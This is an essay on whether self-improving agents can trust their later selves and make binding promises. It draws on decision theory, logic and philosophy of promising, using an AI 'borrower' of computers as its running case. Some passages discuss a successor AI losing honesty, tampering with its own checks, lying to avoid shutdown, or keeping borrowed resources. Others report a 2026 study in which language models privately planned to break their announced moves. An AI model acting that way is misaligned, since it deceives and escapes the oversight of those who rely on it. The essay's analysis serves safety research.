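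Weaver handles these cases by adding the notion of an "assertible" statement, one for which someone could give a perfect rational justification. In the new system, anything true is assertible, but there is no general rule for inferring that an assertible statement is true. Leaving this rule out avoids the contradiction. The system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver also proves that if the original arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves that one is assertible. Designers could therefore let the machine act on anything it proves assertible. The machine still can't prove that whatever is assertible is true, so the designers have to take that on trust when they decide to let it act this way.

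### Trusting your later beliefs

Most agents have opinions about far more than they can prove, so it matters when they should trust their own later opinions. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule called the reflection principle. If $P_0$ is your probability now and $P_t$ your probability at a later time, then

$$P_0(A \mid P_t(A) = r) = r.$$

If you learn that tomorrow you will be 80% sure it will rain on Sunday, you should be 80% sure now. This is usually sensible, because tomorrow you will have seen another forecast and won't have forgotten today's.

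David Christensen gave the best-known counterexample in 1991. Suppose you know that someone has slipped a drug into your coffee that makes people confident they can fly. You should expect to be 99% sure in an hour that you can fly, but that is no reason to be 99% sure now. Forgetting causes a similar problem. You should be sure tonight what you had for dinner, even though you will be unsure a year from now.

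Van Fraassen had defended the principle by pointing out that people who break it can lose money for certain. Suppose you know you have taken the drug. You would sell a ticket now for $1 that pays $100 if you can fly, and in an hour you would buy it back for $98. You lose $97 whether you can fly or not. Christensen replied, rightly it seems, that a husband and wife with different opinions can lose money to a bookmaker in the same way, and nobody concludes that they are irrational unless they agree.

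 The sure loss shows that your opinions will differ at two times, not that your present opinion is the mistaken one.

The borrower should therefore defer to its successor's opinions only if it expects them to come from better evidence or more careful thought. Suppose it foresees that in ten years it will be certain the loan was unjust. This gives it a reason to doubt the loan today if it would become certain by learning that the lender had lied, but not if, as with Christensen's drug, the certainty would come from a distorting influence, such as training that rewarded it for keeping hardware.

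*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal version of self-trust. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, treating each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A reasoner whose prices change over time is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. For example, its price for a statement must eventually settle, because a trader could otherwise keep buying when the price was low and selling when it was high. The paper proves that a computer can run a logical inductor.

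Self-trust follows from the same condition. *Logical Induction* (2016) explains that, roughly speaking, a logical inductor assigns $\varphi$ a probability of at least 95% given that it will later assign $\varphi$ more than 95%, even if its unconditional probability for $\varphi$ is low today.

The inductor departs from van Fraassen's formula only for paradoxes, where following the formula would be a mistake. Let $\varphi$ be the statement "my future self will give this statement a probability below 0.5". If the future probability is exactly 0.5, then $\varphi$ is false, so the inductor assigns $\varphi$ a very low probability in that case. Given only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns $\varphi$ a probability of roughly 0.5.

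This guarantee holds only in the long run, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. It also assumes that the same process will produce the later beliefs, without interference from anything like Christensen's drug. It covers only beliefs, so it doesn't help a borrower whose successor has accurate beliefs but no longer cares about returning the computers.

### Agents with no wish to change themselves

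*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in terms of preferences. An agent trusts its later self if it would not choose to modify that self, given the chance. Properties "tile" if an agent that has them doesn't want to change them, so they repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over $10 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $10. Paying now gains the agent nothing, and under the two most popular decision theories it should refuse. But before the toss, being an agent that pays had an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so an updateless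 agent pays. It therefore has no reason to rewrite itself before the toss, unlike an agent that would refuse.

It is easy to prove that an agent which chooses all its responses in advance gains nothing from self-modification, as long as the world rewards it only for what it does and not for how it thinks. But no real agent could plan everything in advance, and an agent that did would never need to trust its later decisions. Demski and colleagues therefore prove a similar theorem about an agent that decides each case as it comes up and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. They need several assumptions:

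- Each self-modification changes the response to just one observation and can't cause further modifications.
- A forced response is worth exactly as much as the same response freely chosen.
- The agent's separate decisions don't work against each other.
- The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best choice it could have picked in advance.

They admit that the last assumption is strong. It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, which they call "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, calculates that if the agent misjudges this value slightly, its self-trust weakens by only the same amount. The error would still have to shrink towards zero as the agent learned.

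The lender can't rely on this kind of trust alone, because a borrower that secretly plans to keep the computers will also trust a successor with the same plan.

### Keeping the same goal

Everitt and colleagues asked which agents would leave their goals alone even if they could rewrite themselves at any time. They found that it depends on how the agent evaluates a rewrite. Take their chess program, which can replace its goal with one that is always fully satisfied, and suppose that it earns 0.6 points per move by playing well. After the rewrite it would stop playing and earn nothing by its old goal, but would score 1 per move by its new one. If it values each move at 0.9 times the move before, a steady income of $x$ per move is worth $x/(1 - 0.9) = 10x$. These figures are invented, but they show how three kinds of agent would compare the options:

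| How the program evaluates its future | Playing on | Rewriting its goal |
|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| By its present goal, ignoring how the rewrite would change its conduct | 6 | 6 |
| By its present goal, allowing for the change in its conduct | 6 | 0 |

A program that judges outcomes by its future goal will rewrite itself. One that ignores how a rewrite would change its conduct has no reason to make or avoid one, so it might destroy its goal by accident. Only a program that judges by its present goal and foresees the change in its conduct will reliably refuse to rewrite itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for such a program leaves its behaviour essentially unchanged, though the program may still make harmless changes, such as speeding itself up. They assume that the program always picks the action it judges best, and that neither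 its goal nor its beliefs about the world depend directly on whether it has modified itself.

An agent that borrows computers can keep its goal and still stop returning them. If it returns small loans only because it wants bigger ones later, a successor with exactly the same goal will keep the computers once it no longer needs lenders.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the result breaks down if the agent's choices are slightly imperfect. Their agent always picks an action whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which was 0.9 in the chess example, the most it can lose by step $t$ is

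$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the future is worth at most 10 at any step. Because of discounting, the possible loss grows from 0.01 at the start to about 1 by step 45 and all 10 by step 67. At the start, everything from step 67 onwards is worth only $10 \times 0.9^{66}$, slightly less than 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 might rewrite itself in a way that ruins all of it. An agent that can't rewrite itself has to choose again at step 67, when those later rewards matter much more to it.

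Other flaws are less dangerous. If the agent chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal, inaccurate beliefs about the world or the wrong discount factor, the possible loss doesn't grow over time. With an error of 0.01 in the goal, it is at most 0.2 out of 10. Tětek and colleagues consider the worst case, in which the agent can make any rewrite at any time and nobody corrects it, and they don't claim that every such agent would decline this fast. But a borrower that cares little about year ten has little reason to be careful about what its successor will do then.

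### Approving one revision at a time

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for something better. Schmidhuber argued that any rewrite that passes this test is globally optimal, because the proof takes into account the alternatives the machine might have found by waiting. This assumes that the machine's axioms correctly describe its hardware, its environment and its goal.

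Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine also faces the Löbian obstacle. It can't prove that a new version using the same proof system will be consistent. It also has trouble showing that a rewrite is better than staying as it is, because it can't prove that its present proof system is consistent either. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the machine can't rule out that staying as it is would lead it, by luck, to the best possible action.

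Builders of self-improving systems now mostly test new versions on benchmarks instead of asking for proofs. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and language models makes it worth asking for proofs again.

Whatever method the builders use, some procedure has to approve or reject each revision. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a limit on all such procedures, which they call gates. A gate is sound if it approves only real improvements, and complete if it approves every real improvement. They prove that no gate which always reaches a verdict can be both. Suppose the current program $p$ outputs 0 and an output of 1 would be better. They construct a new program $q$ that runs the gate $V$ on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

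$$q \text{ outputs } \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V \text{ approves replacing } p \text{ with } q,\\ 1 & \text{if } V \text{ rejects it.}\end{cases}$$

If the gate approves $q$, then $q$ is no better than $p$, and if it rejects $q$, it has missed an improvement. This is the same construction as the contrary program, with an approval in place of a prediction. A randomized gate also fails, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. So does a gate that only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals, when the proposals can depend on its choice.

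The proof allows for a sound gate. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and so is one that approves only what it can prove from true axioms. The lender can tolerate a borrower that misses many improvements, so it should require soundness but not completeness.

A gate can be both sound and complete if it has a limited number of proposals to check and checks each one's behaviour over a limited time, because it can run them all. But it is then sound only by that limited test. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of revisions in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. With a one-year trial, for instance, each version could behave slightly better than the last during the trial and slightly worse afterwards.

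In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) think that sustained self-improvement requires introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to decide what to change. They start from John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that machines below some level of complexity could build only simpler ones, while machines above it could build others at least as complex as themselves. A machine that reproduces itself needs both working parts and a description of those parts. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's recursion theorem, by which a program can obtain its own code, to construct a program that simulates itself and uses the result to change itself. They prove that this program is equivalent, in a certain sense, to a Gödel machine and can't always tell whether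 a change is an improvement.

The introspection threshold is a hypothesis, and its proponents judge that language models have not reached it because the models lack full access to their own workings. The formal results assume a system that can recover an adequate description of itself and modify any relevant part. But a system could also improve without introspection, by changing a copy of itself and measuring how the copy performs. Even a full self-description wouldn't guarantee correct self-prediction, since the contrary program can read all its own code and still predicts itself wrongly.

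### A hundred revisions

Suppose the borrower is honest today, and each revision keeps its honesty with probability $p$, regardless of what happened at the other revisions. If lost honesty never returns, the chance that it survives $n$ revisions is $p^n$:

| Chance of surviving one revision | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
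| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If each revision has a 99% chance of preserving the borrower's honesty, the borrower would probably lose it over a hundred revisions. For the borrower to have a 95% chance of staying honest through all hundred, each revision could have a failure rate of only about 1 in 1,950.

Real revisions are unlikely to be independent. If the borrower's method of revising itself is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 2% failure rate each time, the chance of surviving the first revision is still 0.99. But the chance of surviving a hundred is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.98^{100}$, or about 0.57, compared with about 0.37 if the revisions were independent. Dependence can also make things worse. If every revision has to pass the same flawed test, the borrower may drift in a direction that the test can't detect, much as one model's safety score slipped a little at a time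 over 200 training steps.

Checking and repair make a bigger difference, because a lost trait can then return. Let $h_n$ be the chance that the borrower is honest after $n$ revisions. Suppose each revision destroys honesty with probability $a$, and a dishonest borrower has a chance $r$ of being caught and repaired at each revision. Then

$$h_{n+1} = (1-a)\,h_n + r\,(1-h_n),$$

which settles at $r/(a+r)$. With $a = 0.01$ and $r = 0.2$, the borrower is honest with probability about 0.95 after a hundred revisions, and still about 0.95 after a thousand. Without repair, the figure for a hundred was 0.37. The checks don't have to be very good, since these miss a dishonest borrower four times out of five.

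The checks do have to keep working after the borrower has become dishonest. A borrower that loses some of its skill at chess will want to repair the loss, and still has the judgement to do so, but one that has stopped caring whether it returns the computers has no reason to start caring again. If it runs its own checks, $r$ may therefore fall to zero just when it matters. The lender could run the checks instead, or an earlier copy of the borrower could, provided the successor can't alter either the checks or the copy. Either would still have to judge a successor more capable than itself.

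## When a self-prediction can ground a promise

Outside checks protect the lender only while somebody keeps running them, but a promise should hold without supervision. A promise also differs from a forecast. If the borrower keeps the computers after forecasting that it would return them, it was mistaken, but if it had promised to return them, it acted wrongly and the lender has a complaint that only the lender can waive.

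Promising gives the borrower a new reason to return the computers. Suppose, using invented figures, that it would return them with probability 0.70 if it only forecast that it would, and 0.85 if it promised to. When deciding whether it may promise, the borrower should use 0.85, because that is the probability that it would return them after promising. The promise raises the lender's chance of getting the computers back by 15 percentage points. If the two probabilities were equal, the promise would give the lender nothing beyond what the forecast gives.

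### A million dollars for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes a case in which foreseeing your own conduct seems to stop you from committing yourself. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects at midnight that you intend to drink it the following afternoon, he will pay you a million dollars in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin, and you may change your mind once you have the money.

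Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, and intending to drink sounds easier than drinking. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument that you can't do it, roughly as follows:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that.
2. You will therefore have no good reason to drink and a substantial reason not to, which is the pain.
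3. You know this tonight.
4. You can't intend to do something that you believe you will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
5. You therefore can't form the intention, and you don't get the money.

Planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

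The billionaire's contract forbids several tricks that would work, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or a hypnotist to implant the intention. Promising to drink would also work, if you promised somebody who would never release you, because you would still have a reason to drink tomorrow afternoon. But you would have to still care about promises by then, which is safe to assume over one day but much less so over ten years. A promise to yourself is weaker because, as Levy points out, you would have made it to get rich, you would already be rich by the afternoon, and breaking it would hurt nobody.

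### Would a rational agent drink?

*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* notes that the philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen are the best-known dissenters. They think you can intend to drink the toxin because drinking it would be rational.

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) begins with a story adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, a neighbour's will be ready a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The neighbour will help first only if the farmer sincerely assures them of help in return. But the farmer is about to sell up and move to Florida, has no particular feeling for the neighbour, and will gain nothing by helping once the first harvest is in. A farmer who always does whatever is best from that moment on knows the help won't be returned, and so can't sincerely give the assurance. If the neighbour is good at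 spotting insincerity, both harvest alone.

Gauthier's solution is to judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the actions it makes possible. A farmer who keeps his assurances can give them sincerely and so gets help with the harvest. Keeping them is therefore the rational way to deliberate, and returning the help is rational too. The same reasoning applies to the toxin. If it would convince the billionaire, you would willingly spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth that would release the toxin in the morning. Making up your mind to drink would get you the same million without the bad night. Gauthier adds that you should commit yourself only if you expect to end up better off than if you had made no commitment.

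McClennen calls this "resolute choice". Orthodox theories of rational choice consider only what lies ahead, but Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, describes McClennen's rational agent as sometimes treating a past decision as a reason to act, even a decisive one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), both philosophers hold that rationality *requires* you to drink the toxin if you did well to adopt the plan. Many people find this so hard to accept that they count it against the theory. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both versions.

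Derek Parfit objects that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he imagines two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, which is sensible because it makes threatening him pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bully threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On an early version of Gauthier's view, it would be rational for the victim to refuse and die. Gauthier later revised the view, and Parfit revised the example to match.

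Parfit also points out that being trustworthy helps you while you are negotiating an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, you might do better to lose the trait just long enough to break your word, if nobody would find out. This matters more for an agent that can modify itself, because people can seldom drop a trait at will, while a program that can edit its own motives might. If the program became trustworthy only because that was to its advantage, it would have the same reason to stop once breaking its word served it better.

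The lender needs to know whether this borrower is the kind of agent that would drink the toxin, and doesn't have to decide whether drinking it is rational. Gauthier's theory can't settle whether an agent whose aims will change would drink, because it deals with someone whose aim stays the same. In a footnote, Gauthier accepts that people sometimes reasonably change their minds when their values change, but he sets those cases aside.

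### The driver in the desert

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man whose car breaks down in a desert. He stops the only other driver nearby and promises a large reward for a lift home, but he can't pay until they arrive. He never does anything he knows will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. Once he is home, paying would only make him worse off, so he knows he wouldn't pay. The driver can tell, and leaves him in the desert.

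He can't save himself by offering more, since he wouldn't pay the larger sum either. His fate depends on his policy, in particular on what he would do in a situation he will now never reach, and on the driver's ability to read that policy. A man who would pay gets home and pays the reward. An updateless agent, which does whatever it would earlier have wanted to commit itself to, would also pay, so it gets the lift.

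The driver doesn't have to be a perfect judge. Let $L$ be what the rescue is worth to the stranded man, $c$ the cost of paying, and $r$ the chance that the driver reads him correctly, whichever kind of man he is. If he would pay, he can expect $r(L - c)$. If he wouldn't, he can expect $(1 - r)L$. Being someone who pays is therefore the better policy when

$$r > \frac{L}{2L - c}.$$

If the rescue is worth $1,000,000 and the reward is $1,000, honesty is worthwhile even if the driver's predictions are only very slightly better than a coin toss. The loan is harder, because giving back the computers might cost the borrower almost as much as the loan was worth. If it would cost 90% as much, the borrower gains from honesty only when the lender predicts correctly more than about 91% of the time.

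The billionaire's scanner detects only a present intention, but the driver needs to know whether the man will pay. Someone who sincerely intends at midnight to drink the toxin keeps the million even if they change their mind at breakfast. A man who sincerely intends to pay but changes his mind in town leaves the driver unpaid, just as a liar would. Intentions rarely change during a drive of a few hours, so reading the man's intentions is good enough. Even a perfect scanner would show a lender only what the borrower intends today, and that may change before the loan is due.

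### Promising against the odds

People often admire promises made without good evidence that they will be kept. In *A crisis of commitment*, an essay published by Oxford University Press, Berislav Marušić considers a smoker who decides to quit and a couple who promise to be faithful for life. They know that they will be tempted and that people often fail, and they have usually gathered no evidence about their own chances, so they don't seem entitled to predict that they will succeed. If a promise requires such a prediction, they aren't entitled to promise either. Yet one partner may be asking the other to rely on the promise when taking on children and a thirty-year mortgage.

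Marušić answers that the promise rests on a different kind of reason. As far as your future conduct is up to you, you can settle what you will do by considering whether it is worth doing. A smoker who sees good reason to stop can decide to stop. On Marušić's view, she can then believe that she will stop because she has decided to, even though the evidence alone wouldn't support that belief. His view combines Hieronymi's distinction between *whether you will* and *whether to* with the claim that answering the practical question can entitle you to an answer to the factual one.

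One objection is that this allows wishful thinking. Parfit argues against Gauthier that a belief's usefulness is no evidence that it is true. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that acting rationally requires being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie, the belief would be worth having but still false. Marušić can reply that the smoker believes she will stop because of her reasons to stop, not because the belief would do her good, and that she is able to stop. Someone who believes their lottery ticket will win because they need the money can't affect the draw.

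This reply is convincing for an act that can follow at once. If the smoker decides to put out the cigarette in her hand, she will almost certainly do it, and an observer who knew of her decision would expect her to. But giving up for a year takes hundreds of further choices that her present decision doesn't settle, many of them made when she is irritable and craving a cigarette. The people in the relapse statistics had made the same decision, and in Sheeran's figures nearly half of those who intended to do something failed to do it. Her resolve justifies more confidence only to the extent that such resolve usually lasts.

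She can still promise sincerely, but she has to intend to stop and accept that she will have let someone down if she doesn't. She doesn't have to be confident, provided she is honest about the odds with anyone relying on her. Her husband might reasonably accept a promise that came with the warning that most people fail the first time. The lender, however, can't adopt her point of view, even if Marušić is right about it. The lender doesn't decide whether the computers come back, and so can only go by the evidence.

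Marušić's essay recommends choices that keep us away from temptation, but advises against "planning for failure". It is hard to see how we could make such choices without planning for failure. People throw out the cigarettes in the house because they think they might otherwise smoke them.

### Resolutions

The philosopher Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), describes a commitment that starts from this expectation. He calls it a resolution, an intention that people form partly to withstand desires they expect to have later. Temptation often changes what we think best as well as what we want, so a tempted person who reconsiders may sincerely conclude that it is fine to give in. A resolution is meant to stop us from reconsidering.

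An example from Verbeek shows why this can be sensible. A man inherits a cellar of fine wine, and then his doctor tells him that he will die within a year if he keeps drinking. He resolves to stop. That evening he thinks that one more bottle won't hurt. He is right, but the same will be true every evening until the cellar is empty. On Holton's account, he can reasonably refuse to consider the argument, because he made the resolution for evenings like this and has learned nothing new since. If the doctor called to say that he had read out another patient's results, the man should reconsider.

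To make a resolution, therefore, the man has to foresee only what kind of thought will tempt him, not whether he will give in. The borrower could foresee some of the thoughts it is likely to have, such as that it makes better use of the machines than the lender would, or that another month won't matter, and resolve now not to treat them as reasons to reconsider. But a far more capable successor will come up with arguments that nobody could have listed in advance. These would all be new, as the doctor's call was, but some would still be excuses.

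Michael Bratman, whose work on planning influenced much of this debate, proposes instead that before abandoning a plan, you should ask how you will later feel about having abandoned it. The man with the wine cellar would come to regret drinking, so he should keep to his plan. You wouldn't regret leaving the toxin in its vial, since you would be rich and well, so the test doesn't require you to drink it. This test seems right for people whose values are fairly steady. But it is alarming for the lender, because a successor with different values might keep the computers and never regret it.

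### The Russian nobleman

In another of Parfit's examples from *Reasons and Persons*, a young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a legal document that will give it away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse consent, even if he later asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of her husband as a corrupted later self and not as the man who asked for the promise.

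If he does ask in middle age, Parfit thinks the wife might feel that he can't release her, because she gave her word to the young man she married. But her loyalty doesn't show that the young man had the right to decide for the older one. A young landowner who despises socialism might suspect that he will accept it by fifty, and sign a document that prevents him from ever giving his land away. If an earlier self has authority simply because it comes first, this landowner has as much authority over his later self as the young socialist has over his. Anyone who sides with the socialist but not the landowner is probably judging their ideals.

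How the change comes about might matter more. The nobleman might lose his sympathy for the poor because he has grown used to being rich, or he might spend twenty years among farmers and learn that the scheme would ruin them. The same issue arose for beliefs in Christensen's drug example, since a later opinion deserves deference only if it comes from better evidence or thought. But the nobleman must sign the document before he knows which kind of change he will undergo.

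The lender's claim is easier to defend than the young socialist's. In the story, the peasants have given the nobleman nothing, but the lender handed over the computers because of the borrower's word, and the successor will have had the benefit. Similarly, executors pay an estate's debts before the heir receives it, even if the heir thinks little of the person who incurred them. On this view, the successor owes the computers because of what the lender did, so the earlier borrower needs no special authority over the later one. Parfit is more doubtful about carrying promises forward. He thinks one could plausibly reply to someone who promises on behalf of "all my later selves" that people can bind only their present selves, just as they can't bind other people. Even if the successor does owe the computers, it may not care about the debt.

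### Ropes, reputation and motives

An agent that doubts its later self can bind it by outside constraint, by reputation, or by changing its own motives. Odysseus used an outside constraint when he had his crew tie him to the mast, so that he could hear the Sirens sing without steering towards them. Knowing that he might give in was reason enough to do this, since if he would have resisted anyway, the ropes would only have caused him some discomfort. But he had to be right about the strength of the ropes and the loyalty of the crew. A borrower that binds itself in this way has to forecast what its successor will be able to do, but not what it will choose.

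The nobleman's document constrains him in the same way, but it relies on his wife instead of ropes. Verbeek observes that when we authorise someone to interfere with our later choices, we have to ask why that person would do it. By the time the nobleman's wife has to refuse, she will have lived with his older self for years, and her ideals may have faded too.

Reputation leaves the later self free but makes it costly to break a promise. Let $B$ be what the borrower would gain by keeping the computers, $F$ the value of the future dealings it would lose if others found out, and $q$ the chance that they would. If it cares about nothing else, it will return the computers only when

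$$qF \ge B.$$

To apply this, somebody has to forecast what the successor will still want from other people. The lender can probably estimate that about as well as the borrower, since it depends mostly on the successor's circumstances. $F$ is zero for the farmer on his way to Florida, and it becomes zero for a borrower that grows until it no longer needs lenders.

Changing one's own motives means becoming an agent that will want to keep its word when nothing forces it to. The stranded man would have got home if he had been like that. Kavka's "strange people", who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves, would have got home too, and could also collect the billionaire's million. This method needs no physical restraint and works when nobody is watching. But it depends on accurate self-prediction far more than the other methods do, because if the motive fails, nothing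 else will stop the agent from breaking its word.

The borrower would have to be right that it has the motive, rather than just picturing itself as the sort of agent that does. The motive would also have to be stronger than any opposing motives when the time came to act. Giving back something valuable early, at a real sacrifice, would be fair evidence of both. But it would be weak evidence about whether the motive will survive ten years of changes the borrower hasn't yet made, and anyone who wants a promise from a machine before it improves itself would need to know that.

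## Promises meant to survive self-improvement

Kaarel's *Honorable AI* describes a promise of this kind. People find or build an AI about as capable as a person, one they have good reason to think will keep its word. They ask it to stop anyone from building dangerous AI for a thousand years while disturbing human life as little as possible, and they offer it half the universe's resources in return. If it agrees, they stop restricting it, and it can improve itself until nobody could enforce the bargain. It would think so fast that the thousand years might feel to it like more than a million.

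Kaarel calls this "a silly plan" but knows of no better one. He doesn't expect the question to identify trustworthy AIs, since nearly any AI would say yes. People have to do that before asking. The promise is meant to change what an honourable AI does, because Kaarel thinks most honourable AIs would treat people much less well if they hadn't given their word.

### How a truthful "yes" could be enough

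Kaarel's argument has four premises:

1. The agent never lies, and never confuses itself on purpose so that it can sincerely say something false.
2. If it could do something and wants to commit to it, it can change itself into someone who will do it.
3. It can tell whether the change has worked.
4. It prefers the deal to no deal.

An agent like this can only answer with a truthful "no" or a truthful "yes". It would rather have the deal, so it changes itself, checks the result and says yes. If the premises are true, it will then do what it said, or at least do its best to.

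This avoids one weakness of self-simulation. The agent can keep working on itself until the answer is yes, so it doesn't have to discover what it would do if left alone. But it still has to know when to stop, and even an honest agent can misjudge whether it has succeeded. Suppose 1,000 agents that never lie try to change themselves, and 300 succeed. If their self-examination passes 95% of the successes but also 20% of the failures, 285 agents will say yes correctly and 140 will say it by mistake. Only 67% of these honest promises would come from agents that had succeeded.

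An agent that reasoned this way about every offer would also be easy to exploit. A kidnapper could demand half of its income for life, and the agent would turn itself into one that pays. Kaarel therefore thinks an agent should decide in advance which kinds of offer it will accept, and refuse unfair ones even when accepting would be better at the time. He considers the thousand-year bargain fair, but the successor would have to agree that it is, and may have different ideas about fairness.

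### Never lying

Kaarel thinks the first premise is easy to meet and writes that "if you want to be like this, you just can." A commenter agrees that anyone can stop saying things they know to be false, but doubts that it is as easy to avoid ever confusing yourself for your own convenience. For example, the borrower might avoid thinking about how much it will want the computers in ten years, then sincerely say it expects no difficulty.

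The deal also puts pressure on the agent. In one version, the AI that hears the offer is a temporary copy, and people shut it down if it refuses. Kaarel worries that some otherwise honourable minds would feel entitled to lie when a truthful "no" would get them shut down, especially if they thought the people asking had treated them unfairly. He suggests letting an AI that refuses live a long life anyway.

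How often a current language model keeps its word can depend heavily on the situation. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a model played ten rounds of various games. In each round, every copy wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then moved. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 15.3% in a game where the group's reward depended on whoever made the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the effort game, but broke 61.9% of them in a game where someone had to volunteer to take a loss. Where models broke their word most often, they had usually written in their private plans that they intended to.

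Announcements were weaker than promises because making one didn't lower a player's payoff and players were free to act differently. Breaking one didn't always hurt anyone. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, repeatedly announced that it would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the group better off. But someone who had watched Claude play only the effort game would have had good reason to say that it never breaks its word.

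### Becoming someone who will do it

Kaarel thinks the second premise is harder to meet, especially for a commitment that has to last through a lot of learning. When a commenter asks whether he could make such a promise to aliens himself, he says he doesn't know how to become someone who would keep it, and would suggest better candidates instead. He gives nobody more than a 90% chance of both making the promise and keeping it, though he thinks he could find such a person by investigating. He guesses that fewer than 100,000 people alive are suitable, and perhaps fewer than 100.

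If he only had to press a button after a year, he would promise to do it and then do it. He might also promise not to kill the aliens. But he doubts he could honestly promise to do a vast amount of repetitive and unpleasant work. He wonders whether he could find a way to do the job with little drudgery, but adds, "my outside view doesn't let me promise anyway, currently".

His introspection and the outside view disagree about his own promise not to kill the aliens. He says he feels that he "totally could" keep it, but the outside view makes him cautious. He relies on the outside view, as Epley and Dunning's students should have done when they predicted how many of them would buy flowers.

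If other careful agents do the same, the lender may be left mostly with promises that won't be kept. Suppose there are 200 agents, all of them honest, and 100 would keep the promise while 100 wouldn't. If 60 of the first group refuse out of caution and only 20 of the second do, the lender gets 40 promises that would be kept and 80 that wouldn't. Kaarel expects that some honourable AIs would refuse because they feared failing, and suggests asking them to promise only their best effort. More of them could honestly agree to that, but the lender would get a weaker assurance.

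He also suggests making the promise easier to keep by having the AI agree not to improve itself very much until the work is done. He thinks that the job might not need a much greater mind and that a very able person who could think a hundred times faster and copy themselves might be enough. Someone could even keep the promise because they believed God would punish them for breaking it, provided they didn't change so much that they lost the belief.

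The limit should help, because fewer revisions give the AI fewer chances to lose its honesty. The lender can also check it early on, since an AI that breaks the limit in its first year has already broken its word. But the limit is itself a promise that each successor must keep, and a successor that finds the work slow will have a strong motive to think one more improvement would be harmless.

Kaarel accepts that an agent can sincerely intend to keep its promise and still lose its values by accident. He thinks that most people, if given many quick ways to improve themselves, would go badly wrong, and might end up viewing their friends and family much as they now view ants. He hopes a careful agent near the top of the human range could avoid this, perhaps with the help of a guidebook, which nobody has written yet.

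### Telling whether the change has worked

An agent that sincerely believes it has committed itself may be wrong, even over a very short period. In 27.9% of its turns in the game where someone had to volunteer, GPT-5.2 planned a move, truthfully announced it, and then did something else. It had seen the other players' announcements by then, so it may have changed its mind. But anyone who makes a promise will learn new things before they have to keep it, and the AI in Kaarel's plan would go on learning for what might feel like a million years.

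Agents can also be wrong about what they are able to do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies an old principle from the philosophy of language, that a promise is defective if the speaker can't perform the act. It distinguishes agents that break promises they could have kept from agents that were set up in a way that made keeping them impossible. For example, an assistant with no memory between conversations can't keep a promise to bring something up next week, however honest it is. The AI in Kaarel's plan would need to know much more about itself than whether it remembers past conversations.

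### What a wiser successor may decide

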